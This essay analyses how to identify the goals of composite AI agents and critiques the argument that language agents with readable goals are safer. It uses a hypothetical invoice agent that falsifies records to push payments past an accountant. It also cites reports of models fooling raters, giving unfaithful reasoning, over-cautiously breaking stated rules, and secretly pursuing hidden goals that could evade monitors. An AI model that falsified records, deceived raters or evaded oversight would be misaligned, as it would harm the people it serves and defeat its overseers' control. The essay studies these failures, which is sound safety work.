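People chose the voting procedure, the stopping rule and the sentence in the goal file. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) argues that people should view ethically significant AI behavior as the outcome of political processes, in which people with competing aims decide what to build. On this view, treating the system as the agent draws attention away from those who can answer for it. Robodebt fits this view well, because its formula had no aims, and looking there for the scheme's goal would have missed the government's wish to recover money.

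The people's goal and the system's effective goal can differ, however. An administrator who types $100,000 where the company wanted $10,000 has not changed what the company values, but the agent can now make much larger payments without approval. The substitution test is also awkward to apply here because its result depends on the period considered. If a more careful administrator takes over, the agent behaves exactly as before until that person edits something. The change of administrator therefore makes no difference over an afternoon, though over a year of revisions the administrator may matter more than any other part of the system.

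In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares designers to parents, who help shape their children but don't become the agents of what those children do as adults. Designers, owners and operators can still be responsible for what they built, approved or ran. But even if we knew everyone who was to blame for a payment, we might not be able to predict what the agent will do with the next invoice.

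### The system as a whole

Voting can produce a decision that no component would make alone. Suppose the checkers must also confirm that the goods arrived, and each finds a different fault. One flags an unverified supplier, another a wrong amount, and the third missing goods. Every checker would reject the payment, but each question passes by two votes to one, so a system that votes on each question separately approves it. List and Pettit give a case with the same structure, in which employees who all oppose a pay sacrifice end up approving it.

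*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) generalises the point. It defines a system as having functional agency if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because its response is fixed. The paper argues that simpler agents interacting with each other, with people and with their surroundings can together have more functional agency than any one of them. The invented table of falsification rates supports a similar claim about the whole system, since neither the model nor the text alone accounts for the pattern.

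On another view, asking which part contains the goal is a mistake. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the intentional stance, in which an observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that if these predictions are reliable across a wide range of its behaviour, it really has those beliefs and desires, and nothing inside it has to correspond to them one by one.

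Dennett does not credit a lectern with desires, even though it behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is, because doing so adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew it would stay put. He also points out that a stockbroker could order 500 shares in indefinitely many ways, using different words and gestures, with the same effect on the market. Someone who tracked only the physical movements would miss that pattern. Similarly, if the invoice agent kept clearing invoices by the deadline through changes to its model, prompt and code, that goal would belong to the pattern and not to any of the parts.

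List, unlike Dennett, treats successful prediction as good evidence of agency but holds that being an agent means actually having states that represent the world, states that motivate, and the capacity to act on both. The difference matters when two interpretations fit equally well, because Dennett allows that there may then be no fact about which is correct. An engineer who can't tell whether an agent "pays valid invoices" or "clears the queue" should keep testing, since the two interpretations might predict different behavior when the agent meets a new obstacle. Looking inside the model might also help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined behavioral and internal evidence for a model navigating a grid, and found internal maps that encoded where the agent and its target were.

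A composite agent's effective goal seems best defined as the one that best predicts what the whole system does, since harm depends on that behavior. This definition is a poor guide to repairs, however. A fund could drift because of its model or because of its history, and attributing the drift to the whole system wouldn't distinguish these causes, which need different remedies. The whole system may also add very little to the underlying model, as in the discussion groups whose majority mostly matched it.

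The engineer must also decide what counts as part of the system. If the accountant who rejects doubtful drafts is included, the system may well steer towards valid payments. If the accountant is outside it, the same agent may be steering towards getting invoices past them. Causal and statistical measures of agency make the question more precise, but someone still has to choose which variables to include.

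## Formal tests for finding the goals of a combined system

Several research groups have developed calculations and experiments to test whether a system has a goal. Once an engineer has chosen the variables, these methods give definite answers about what the system steers towards. Most of this work is about single programs, but the work most relevant to scaffolds is about groups of components that behave as one agent.

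### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that connects what a system observes to what it does. A firm is an agent by this definition because it would probably charge less if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to plug a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

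The worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse steps left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter can change either number and let the mouse learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse should step left. If instead the ice now usually sends the mouse the wrong way, it should also step left, so that it slips right towards the cheese.

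The experimenter can also separate goals from means by cutting a causal link. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that position was only a means. A variable counts as a goal if the policy still responds to it after the experimenter has cut all its effects on other variables.

Suppose the invoice agent has been recording missing purchase orders as found. An engineer could change the software so that payment no longer depends on that record, and tell the agent about the change. If the agent then stops falsifying records, it was doing so to get payments through. If it continues, making records look complete may be one of its goals. This test shows the purpose of the behaviour, whereas the substitution test shows which component makes a difference to it.

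The agent has to learn of the change somehow, which complicates the definition. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the old thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

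Language models are harder to classify. Their weights are usually frozen during use, yet a model may act differently when its prompt explains that a tool now works differently. That text could be seen as an ordinary observation to which a fixed policy responds, or as the way the model learns that the world has changed, which is how a person would often learn it. The second reading seems closer to the test's purpose, since the engineer wants to know whether the model's behaviour changes when the consequences of its actions change.

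### When a simple model summarises a complicated one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extend this approach to groups in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Like Dennett, they ascribe agency when doing so predicts behaviour, and they leave aside the shared intentions that many philosophers require of a group agent.

The tests start with a low-level model that lists the parts separately. It specifies what each part observes and affects, and how its policy responds to the policies of the others. A high-level model then describes the same system with fewer variables, perhaps treating several parts as one decision-maker. One translation converts low-level values, such as the action taken, into high-level values. A second converts changes an engineer could make to the parts into changes to the high-level model.

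To test whether the high-level model is a faithful summary, an engineer changes the low-level system, lets it settle, and translates the outcome into high-level terms. The engineer then translates the change itself, applies it to the high-level model, and lets that model settle. The summary is faithful if the two results match for every change that has a translation, and also when the engineer changes nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues call such a summary a mechanized abstraction, and call it "strong" if every possible setting of the high-level parts also corresponds to some low-level change.

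The changes do the same job as the obstacle in the substitution test, which separates goals that look identical in ordinary work.

Within either model, a part is an agent if its policy is a rational response to some utility function in every context. Rational usually means "best response", a policy with the highest expected utility given what everything else does. Every policy meets this definition, because every policy is a best response under a utility function that values all outcomes equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two contexts when given the same inputs.

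### The actor and the critic

The clearest case comes from reinforcement learning, where many systems contain an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward that each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's objective is to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward, so neither part is maximising the true reward.

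Suppose the actor can go left or right, and either move leads to state X or state Y. Going left leads to Y 20% of the time and going right leads to Y 70% of the time. If r(X) and r(Y) are the chances of a reward in each state, and s is the chance that an action leads to Y, an accurate critic predicts

Q = r(X)·(1 − s) + r(Y)·s

for that action.

| | r(X) | r(Y) | Prediction for left | Prediction for right | Actor goes |
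|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.66 | Right |
| Rewards swapped | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.34 | Left |

A single agent that has no critic and picks whichever action has the higher expected true reward would also go right with the original rewards and left after the swap. Jørgensen and colleagues prove in Proposition 17 that this agent and the pair act the same way for all values of these probabilities. The single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the pair, and its one decision-maker is a best-response agent whose utility is the reward. The proof mostly consists of substituting the critic's formula into the actor's comparison, which gives the same comparison that the single agent would make.

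Drawing the critic as the only agent suggests that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, since neither lies between the critic's prediction and its score. Kenton and colleagues recognised that this was wrong. They suggested that a coarser, single-agent diagram was also accurate but gave no argument for it, which Jørgensen and colleagues later supplied.

The result assumes an accurate critic. With the original rewards, if the critic wrongly predicted 0.8 for going left, the actor would go left and collect a reward only 26% of the time, because the pair would be maximising the critic's mistaken prediction rather than the actual reward.

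A scaffold can easily have this structure. Suppose one model drafts several versions of a payment request, a second model predicts how likely the accountant is to approve each one, and code submits the version with the highest predicted chance. Nobody gave either model the goal of winning the accountant's approval, but if the predictions are good, the whole system steers towards it, and an inattentive accountant may approve invalid payments.

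Parts that share a goal don't always amount to one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two players who each score 1 if both choose option 0, 2 if both choose option 1, and nothing if they differ. Once both have chosen option 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose option 1 for both. The pair fails the test if each player only responds to the other's current choice, but passes if each chooses on the assumption that the other will then adjust. The algorithm in "Discovering Agents" labels parts with a shared utility as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is an error and hope to fix it.

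### What fixed parts cannot become

An engineer may want assurance that a collection of simple parts has not become an agent. Proposition 16 of Jørgensen and colleagues gives a limited guarantee of this kind. A decision-making variable in the high-level model is not a non-trivial agent if all these conditions hold:

- The high-level model is a strong abstraction of the low-level one.
- The translation of the variable's inputs loses no information, so two different low-level inputs never become the same high-level input.
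- Every low-level mechanism that makes up the variable is independent, which means that its policy stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

The proof compares any two settings of the rest of the high-level model. Because the abstraction is strong, an engineer could produce both settings in the low-level system. The parts keep the same policies in both, so they respond identically to identical inputs. The translation preserves the inputs, so the high-level variable also responds identically, whereas a non-trivial agent would have to respond differently for at least one pair of settings.

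The result fails without the condition on inputs. For example, a fixed rule might pay suppliers on a list and reject all others, while a high-level model records only that an invoice arrived. If listed suppliers send half the invoices in March and nine-tenths in April, the approval rate rises from 50% to 90%. In the high-level model, this would look like a decision-maker changing its behaviour, although the rule has not changed.

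For scaffolds, the proposition covers the fixed code on its own. Adding more fixed rules to a set of payment rules doesn't turn it into a non-trivial agent, provided the summary meets the conditions. The proposition doesn't apply to fixed code wrapped around an adaptive model, because a single adaptive part breaks the independence condition. The combination isn't necessarily an agent, though. If the code held every invoice whatever the model requested, the model's adaptation wouldn't affect payments.

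The guarantee can also cover the whole composite agent if the model's weights are frozen and every prompt counts as an ordinary input, because the model then has an independent mechanism. This is not very reassuring. The same frozen model could still falsify a record whenever its prompt described an overdue invoice with no purchase order. A system can do harm without being an agent in this sense, as Robodebt's formula did.

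Whether rules count as fixed also depends on the period considered, as with the substitution test, since an administrator may revise them every month.

### Five countries that vote

Groups can also behave more or less like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues measured this in a simulation without language models, in which five countries with 1,000 citizens in total voted on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point, but were harmed by the world's total. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate those changes into new preferences for five imaginary agents, one per country. They used these agents to predict pollution under 500 sets of changes not used in training, and compared the results with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay at its original level.

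| Voting method | Error treating countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report preferences, and payments reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 | Down 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | Down 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | Up 9.3% |

The 95.0% is the least surprising result, because algebra guarantees that under that method, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each country behaves exactly like a single agent. The remaining error therefore comes from the neural network. The 88.6% is more informative because median voting has no such guarantee, yet this simple fixed rule still made hundreds of people with different preferences predictable as one agent.

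Under the random dictator method, each decision follows the preferences of one citizen, chosen at random each time, so much of the error comes from chance. Jørgensen and colleagues interpret the result as showing that a translation for this method is hard to learn, which is a weaker claim than that no collective agent exists. Still, if a scaffold sends each invoice to a randomly chosen model, there may similarly be no single goal that predicts its decisions well.

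The simulation is a proof of concept. The experimenters gave the imaginary agents preferences of the same mathematical form as the citizens', but real organisations and scaffolds may not have preferences of that form.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The mouse in the next example reaches the cheese most of the time but not always, and a yes-or-no test of agency wastes that information. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better a proposed goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing would. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

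MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | x) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is the decision the system takes after observing x, n is the number of options it had, and the sum runs over its decisions. The expectation E averages over the system's actual behavior. Each m is a predicted policy. The candidates include the most random policy that reaches each achievable level of success at the goal. The measure uses the candidate that best predicts the system's decisions, so a system that pursues the goal imperfectly can still score above zero.

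Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can smell which side it is on. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best candidate also gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

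MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, that random behaviour scores zero, and that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Because of the last property, an engineer using the measure won't attribute a goal such as good weather to the invoice agent.

MEG gives less intuitive results for the invoice agent. In the invented figures given earlier, Model A falsified the record 40% of the time under one instruction and 4% under a stricter one. If its only options are to falsify the record and pay or to hold the invoice, and the proposed goal is getting the payment through, its MEG is 0.02 in the first case and 0.53 in the second. The first score is near zero because the agent's behaviour is close to a coin flip, even though it falsifies the record ten times as often. The second is high even though the agent nearly always works against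 the proposed goal, because MEG ignores direction. MacDermott and colleagues note that policies that do worse than random could be given a negative score. This would fix the second problem but not the first, which matters because an agent can do harm without being predictable.

The maximum score also grows with the number of options. If a tool filter cuts an agent's choices from four to two, its maximum score on one decision falls from 1.39 to 0.69. Someone comparing scores with and without the filter could therefore conclude that the model had become less goal-directed when only its options had changed.

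MEG also mixes motivation with ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell would score low however hard it searched. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

R is the model's result on a task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the best result possible at the model's level of ability. A score of 1 means the model used its full ability, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

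One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool. To estimate R*, they first tested how accurately each model could measure a single block when that was its only task. They then simulated towers built with measurements of that accuracy. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 18 cm and the model's own 17 cm, the model's score is 2/3.

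Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests the measure captures something stable about each model.

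Everitt and colleagues measured commitment only to the goal in the prompt, and they point out that training may have given the models other goals, such as finishing quickly. A low score could mean that a model is weakly goal-directed or that it is pursuing a different goal, which is more worrying. They tested the models without scaffolds, and a scaffold that forced three measurements of each block might well raise the whole system's score without changing the model's tendency to stop early.

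### A veto and a selector

Two scaffolds can both "control" a model yet differ greatly in what determines the outcome. Suppose the invoice agent has four options for handling the missing purchase order. The model scores each option, and each also has a value to the people the agent serves.

| Possible action | Model's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Record the order as found and pay | 10 | −100 |
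| Ask a colleague to make the transfer by hand | 8 | −50 |
| Ask the purchasing team for the order | 3 | 5 |
| Hold the invoice for the accountant | 1 | 4 |

On its own, the model falsifies the record. A veto forbids particular actions. If the company vetoes falsifying records and lets the model choose again, the model asks a colleague to make the transfer, because it ranks that action highest among those left. The result improves from −100 to −50, which is less harmful but still bad.

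A selector ranks the options by its own criterion and takes the best. If it ranks them by value to people, the system asks the purchasing team for the order and the result is 5. Unlike a veto, which narrows the model's choice, a selector supplies the objective, so the model's preferences no longer affect which option is chosen.

The causal test reveals this difference. If we raise the model's score for holding the invoice from 1 to 9, the system with the veto switches to holding it, while the system with the selector doesn't change its action. If we instead raise the value of holding the invoice from 4 to 6, only the system with the selector switches. The outcome therefore depends on the model's scores for the permitted actions when the system has a veto, and on the values someone supplied when it has a selector.

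A company could get the same result from vetoes by also forbidding the hand-made transfer, because the model would then ask the purchasing team. But someone would have to think of that transfer first, and a set of vetoes may cover a different number of such cases as models become more capable. The company could also end the run after the first rejection. If doing nothing is worth zero, that is better than −50 but gives up the 5.

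The selector looks much better here partly because it uses the true values from the table. In practice, someone has to write the ranking or train a model to predict it, and an error in that ranking can be more dangerous than a missing veto. If someone enters 50 instead of −50 for the hand-made transfer, the selector will choose it even if the model ranked it last. A missing veto does harm only when the model favours the action. The selector can also choose only among the options the model proposes, so if those are just the two harmful ones, the best available result is −50.

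A selector that relies on a learned predictor has the same structure as the actor and the critic. If the predictions are accurate, the whole system maximises whatever the predictor was trained to predict. The goal is therefore chosen by whoever designs the score, not by the model. This may be an improvement, especially if people can inspect the score, but it moves the specification gap to the score rather than closing it.

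Vetoes can change the model as well as its options. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system in which a human can override an agent's decisions, and find that an optimal agent generally accounts for the chance of being overridden. How far this happens in practice depends on the learning method. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that some reinforcement-learning algorithms ignore such changes to their actions, while others learn to avoid the ones that reduce their reward. A developer who wants the veto to stay effective therefore has reason to check whether the model trains on episodes in which the veto applied.

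### Who draws the boundary

All these results depend on which variables the model of the system includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. To call something an agent, an observer has to decide where it ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick is part of the person for some purposes and part of the world for others.

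Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the model of a system omits the variable the agent steers towards, their method labels that variable's causes as the goal. An engineer who modelled the invoice agent's records but not its payments could conclude that the agent's goal was tidy records.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong for this purpose. An engineer worried about harm has good reason to include payments in the frame, because the harm happens there, and to separate any parts that could be replaced. Frames can also be compared. For example, the actor and critic are two agents in one frame and a single agent in another, and Proposition 17 proves that the two descriptions agree. But the mathematics doesn't determine whether the accountant is part of the system.

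### Why behaviour is not enough

A separate objection is that behaviour never singles out one goal, even after everyone agrees on the frame. A utility function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, so Jørgensen and colleagues needed the word "non-trivial" to exclude it, but many other candidates remain.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) develop this objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, using variations on the mouse example. If both directions lead into the same black hole, random movement is indistinguishable from skilled pursuit of it. If the mouse reliably reaches the cheese, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Each new test can distinguish some of these goals, but one can always propose a more detailed goal that requires another test. Similarly, an agent that pays valid invoices may have the goal of paying them in all cases,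 or only while someone keeps a log.

They also point out that the measures become very hard to compute when several agents respond to each other. For example, a mouse that sees another walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. This makes the measures hard to use on scaffolds that contain several models, where a reliable measurement would be most useful.

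*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) supports the objection with proofs. One proof constructs a model of the world that fits all of an agent's observed behaviour but gives opposite outcomes in unobserved cases. An agent acting on such a model could look normal throughout testing and behave very differently afterwards.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness can't be objective and only show how well a formal model fits a system. An engineer can accept most of this, because predicting harm only requires a model that fits well in the situations where harm could occur. However, those are often rare situations that testing missed.

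### Looking inside the model

One reply is to examine the model's internal states as well as its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, as the model moves through grids towards a target. The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal states. They then checked the model's moves against both the real grid and the reconstruction.

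On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Judged by behaviour alone, these moves would be evidence that the system pursues the target weakly. Given the reconstruction, many of them look like sensible moves by a system with an imprecise map of the grid. Some matches must be due to chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right. The share ranged from 88.4% in fairly open grids to 37.4% in mazes, so the explanation works least well where the task was hardest.

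In another experiment in the same study, the researchers found signs of a competing goal from the model's behaviour alone. They put a key in the grid but no door for it to open. The model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The stated goal didn't involve keys, so this is a small example of a disposition in the weights competing with a goal in the prompt.

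Reading a map from a model's internal states doesn't prove that the model uses it. When the researchers altered those states to move the agent or the target on the map, behaviour changed only if they altered every layer at once, at a few positions in the text. Altering single layers at the positions the probe had read did not change behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard add that probes leave part of the original problem unsolved, because someone still has to decide which goal a given internal state represents and how finely to describe it.

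For a composite agent, a probe also covers only the learned part. In the example with the missing purchase order, it might show that the model favours falsifying the record, but the result would be the same whether the scaffold used a veto, a selector or nothing. The engineer would have to read the code to learn that the selector makes the system ask the purchasing team instead. The probe would still be useful, because it indicates what the system would do if the selector failed.

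## The argument that readable goals and plans make agents safer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that systems built around language models can keep their goals and plans in plain English. They think this makes such systems far less likely to escape human control than systems whose goals exist only in trained weights. An engineer who could read a system's goals and plans would have less need to probe the model's internal states.

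The two philosophers use "language agent" to mean a language model together with files of sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The surrounding program gives each sentence its role. If the program includes the sentences from one file whenever it prompts the model for a plan, and treats them as the plan's goals, those sentences work as desires. The argument requires only that the agent behave as though it has desires, whether or not it really does.

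Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose characters ran on GPT-3.5. Each character began with a written biography. The program logged what the character observed, had the model score each memory for importance, and supplied the important ones when the model planned the next day. It also had the model draw general conclusions from the log and added them to it. One character, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes. By evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

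### Three problems a written goal might solve

Reward misspecification occurs when developers train a system on a mathematical score that fails to capture what they want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over. A developer could instead tell a language agent to put the red brick on top of the blue one and rely on the model's common sense.

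Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the score is right, because a system may learn a different goal that earned the same score in training. One program learned to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. When researchers moved it to one with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Another program had learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it tended to choose the gem, because its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered. A developer can tell a language agent whether to look for the colour or the shape.

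A system is uninterpretable if people can't work out why it produced a particular output. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that the model inside a language agent is as opaque as any other large network. But they think people can predict the agent from its written goals and plans, just as people predict each other from beliefs and desires even though human brains are opaque too.

However, this argument relies on the common sense of a model that developers also trained on a score. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves mention a program that was trained on human ratings to grasp a ball. It learned to fool the raters by holding its arm between the ball and the camera. Developers also train language models on human ratings, and the models tend to tell people what they want to hear. With a written goal, the company doesn't have to devise a score for good bookkeeping, but the invoice agent's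 model may already have learned the wrong lesson from an earlier score. In that case, the misspecification has moved from the task to the model's training.

### From 10% to 0.05%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply their argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they think of as an agent that can make and pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the chance that people permanently lose control to such systems. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of several propositions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

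| Proposition | Carlsmith | With larger cuts | With smaller cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that rarely seeks power is much harder to build than similar AGI that seeks it | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
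| Product | About 10% | About 0.05% | About 1.9% |

Written goals and constraints should make safe systems easier to build, which lowers the first probability "very substantially" and the second moderately. Readable plans should lower the third very substantially, because people or weaker AI systems could spot a plan to seize power and stop the agent. In the larger set of cuts, "very substantially" means dividing a probability by ten and "moderately" means halving it. In the smaller set, they mean halving it and reducing it by a quarter.

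The headline claim is a roughly tenfold reduction. The worked examples give reductions of 200-fold and about fivefold, so the headline figure doesn't follow from either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer the numbers only as illustrations, which seems fair.

A bigger problem is that the cuts depend on each other. If a model had a goal that appeared nowhere in the text, it would be harder to align and its plans would be harder to detect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the text is a poor guide to what the agent pursues, in which case Carlsmith's original estimate of 9.9% applies, and that the risk is otherwise 0.05%. The overall probability is then 0.1 × 9.9% + 0.9 × 0.05%, or about 1%. This matches the tenfold cut, but over 95% of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the text is misleading.

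The argument therefore holds only if the text fixes the agent's goal and the model acts on what the text means without adding goals of its own. Developers also have to prefer such agents to the alternatives, because the revised probabilities include a judgement that language agents will be common.

### Whether the text settles the goal

An early version of the argument drew objections on online forums. One reader imagined a program that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it before use. It would store an instruction not to write a poem, and the agent would write one. The philosophers replied that anyone who read the program could work out how to translate the stored text. They claim only that people who know the architecture can decode the text, even if its words don't have their ordinary meaning.

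This is a good reply when fixed code does the translating, because people can read the code, but a weaker one when the model translates. Another reader pointed out that language models approximately simulate people, who have many goals they never state.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted that a language agent told to open chests would collect only as many keys as it needed. When a forum reader gave GPT-4 this scenario, it described doing that. But following a sensible plan is harder than describing one. In the grid experiment discussed earlier, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes went after a useless key, which resembles the mistake language agents were supposed to avoid.

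A poker experiment shows that a model can break a written rule it apparently understands. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models estimate their chance of winning a hand and the share of the pot that staying in would cost, restate a rule for comparing the two numbers, and then announce a decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning against a cost of 16.7%. The rule it had just restated required a raise whenever the gap exceeded five points, but the model called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

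About a third of Haiku's interpretable errors were like this, compared with 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. In the main Haiku run, 99.5% of the 218 cases erred on the side of caution, so the model was probably not just bad at comparing numbers. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, whereas a comparison written in code would have produced a raise every time. Excess caution would be fairly benign in an invoice agent, but a disposition that can override a correctly restated rule in one direction could presumably do so in another.

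Written plans may also guide an agent less than their place in the file suggests. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, replayed household tasks in a text simulation with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan, and compared the model's internal states before each action. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. This drop doesn't show that the model forgot the plan, since the agent's later messages repeat parts of it. In Qwen3, the difference grew over time instead.

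Mehta and Datta also tested a scaffold that discards old messages to save space. The agent completed 56.7% of runs with its full history and 22.0% when the scaffold kept only the latest messages. When the scaffold also kept the plan, the agent completed 20.7%, so it apparently needed other parts of the record. This fits Menon and colleagues' finding that an agent's history can outweigh its stated goal. An auditor who reads only the goal and plan files could miss most of what guides the agent.

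### A model that knows it is part of an agent

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, "GPT-10", that has developed its own goals and secretly promotes them while helping an agent plan a Valentine's Day party. They think the model is unlikely to succeed. Nobody has told it that its answers drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and no information about which answers would steer the agent. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so to pursue a long plan it would have to write the plan into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

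Forum readers objected to most of these steps. A prompt might list failed approaches that include the ideas the model would have tried first, so a capable model could guess that it was running in a loop. The model also might not need to store a secret plan, because if similar situations always lead it to the same plan, it can work that plan out again on each call. Developers would also want to train models on long tasks, which would in effect teach the models that they are agents.

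The philosophers replied to this last point by saying that a model trained to act as an agent and left to operate in the world is "something quite different from a language agent". They accepted that some language agents might be no safer than systems built with ordinary reinforcement learning, but claimed that developers can build safer ones.

Since 2023, the leading products have become more like the system the critics described. Developers now train models on tasks that take many steps and require tools, and the prompt in a product such as Codex lists the tools the model can call. To request a tool, the model needs some grasp that its output has effects. Training on these tasks may also teach it to pursue rewards in ways nobody intended, a problem covered in a later section. As in the 2023 description, the weights still usually stay fixed during use, and most of the memory is text.

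With this reply, the philosophers can still claim that some language agents are safer, but the probabilities become harder to defend. If language agents carried no risk and every other kind of AGI carried Carlsmith's 10%, an overall risk of 1% would require 90% confidence that AGI will take the safe form, and an overall risk of 0.05% would require 99.5%.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to prevail over rival designs because they would be more capable, easier to use and easier to explain, and because their safety would attract investment. They foresaw that language agents might struggle with tasks that need practice or experimentation, and suggested adding separate modules that learn narrow skills by reinforcement. Developers went further and trained the central model itself with reinforcement learning.

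One likely reason is that scaffolding alone doesn't make a model good at planning. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) checked every plan and action against a formal description of the task, and ended an agent's attempt if it tried an action the situation didn't allow. It found little evidence that prompting strategies or agent architectures provide planning competence. Scaffolds clearly help with other things, but a developer who needs a better planner probably has to train one. Competition therefore pushes developers away from the condition that was supposed to prevent hidden goals.

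### Whether written reasoning reveals what drives the action

Models now also write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems to strengthen the case for readable agents, because people can inspect the reasoning behind each step as well as the stored goal. Inspecting the reasoning helps only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually produces the action.

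In 2023, researchers found that hints in a prompt could sway GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and that the models' explanations could then justify the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss this finding but were not very worried, because they failed to reproduce the effect with GPT-4 and thought that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts. The second reason looks weak for agents that read outside documents, such as the invoice agent, since much of its prompt comes from suppliers who want to be paid.

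More recent evidence is mixed, but some is encouraging. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model grade chains of thought on whether a person could follow them and whether they contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on hard benchmarks. The method measures how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues say it can't replace tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

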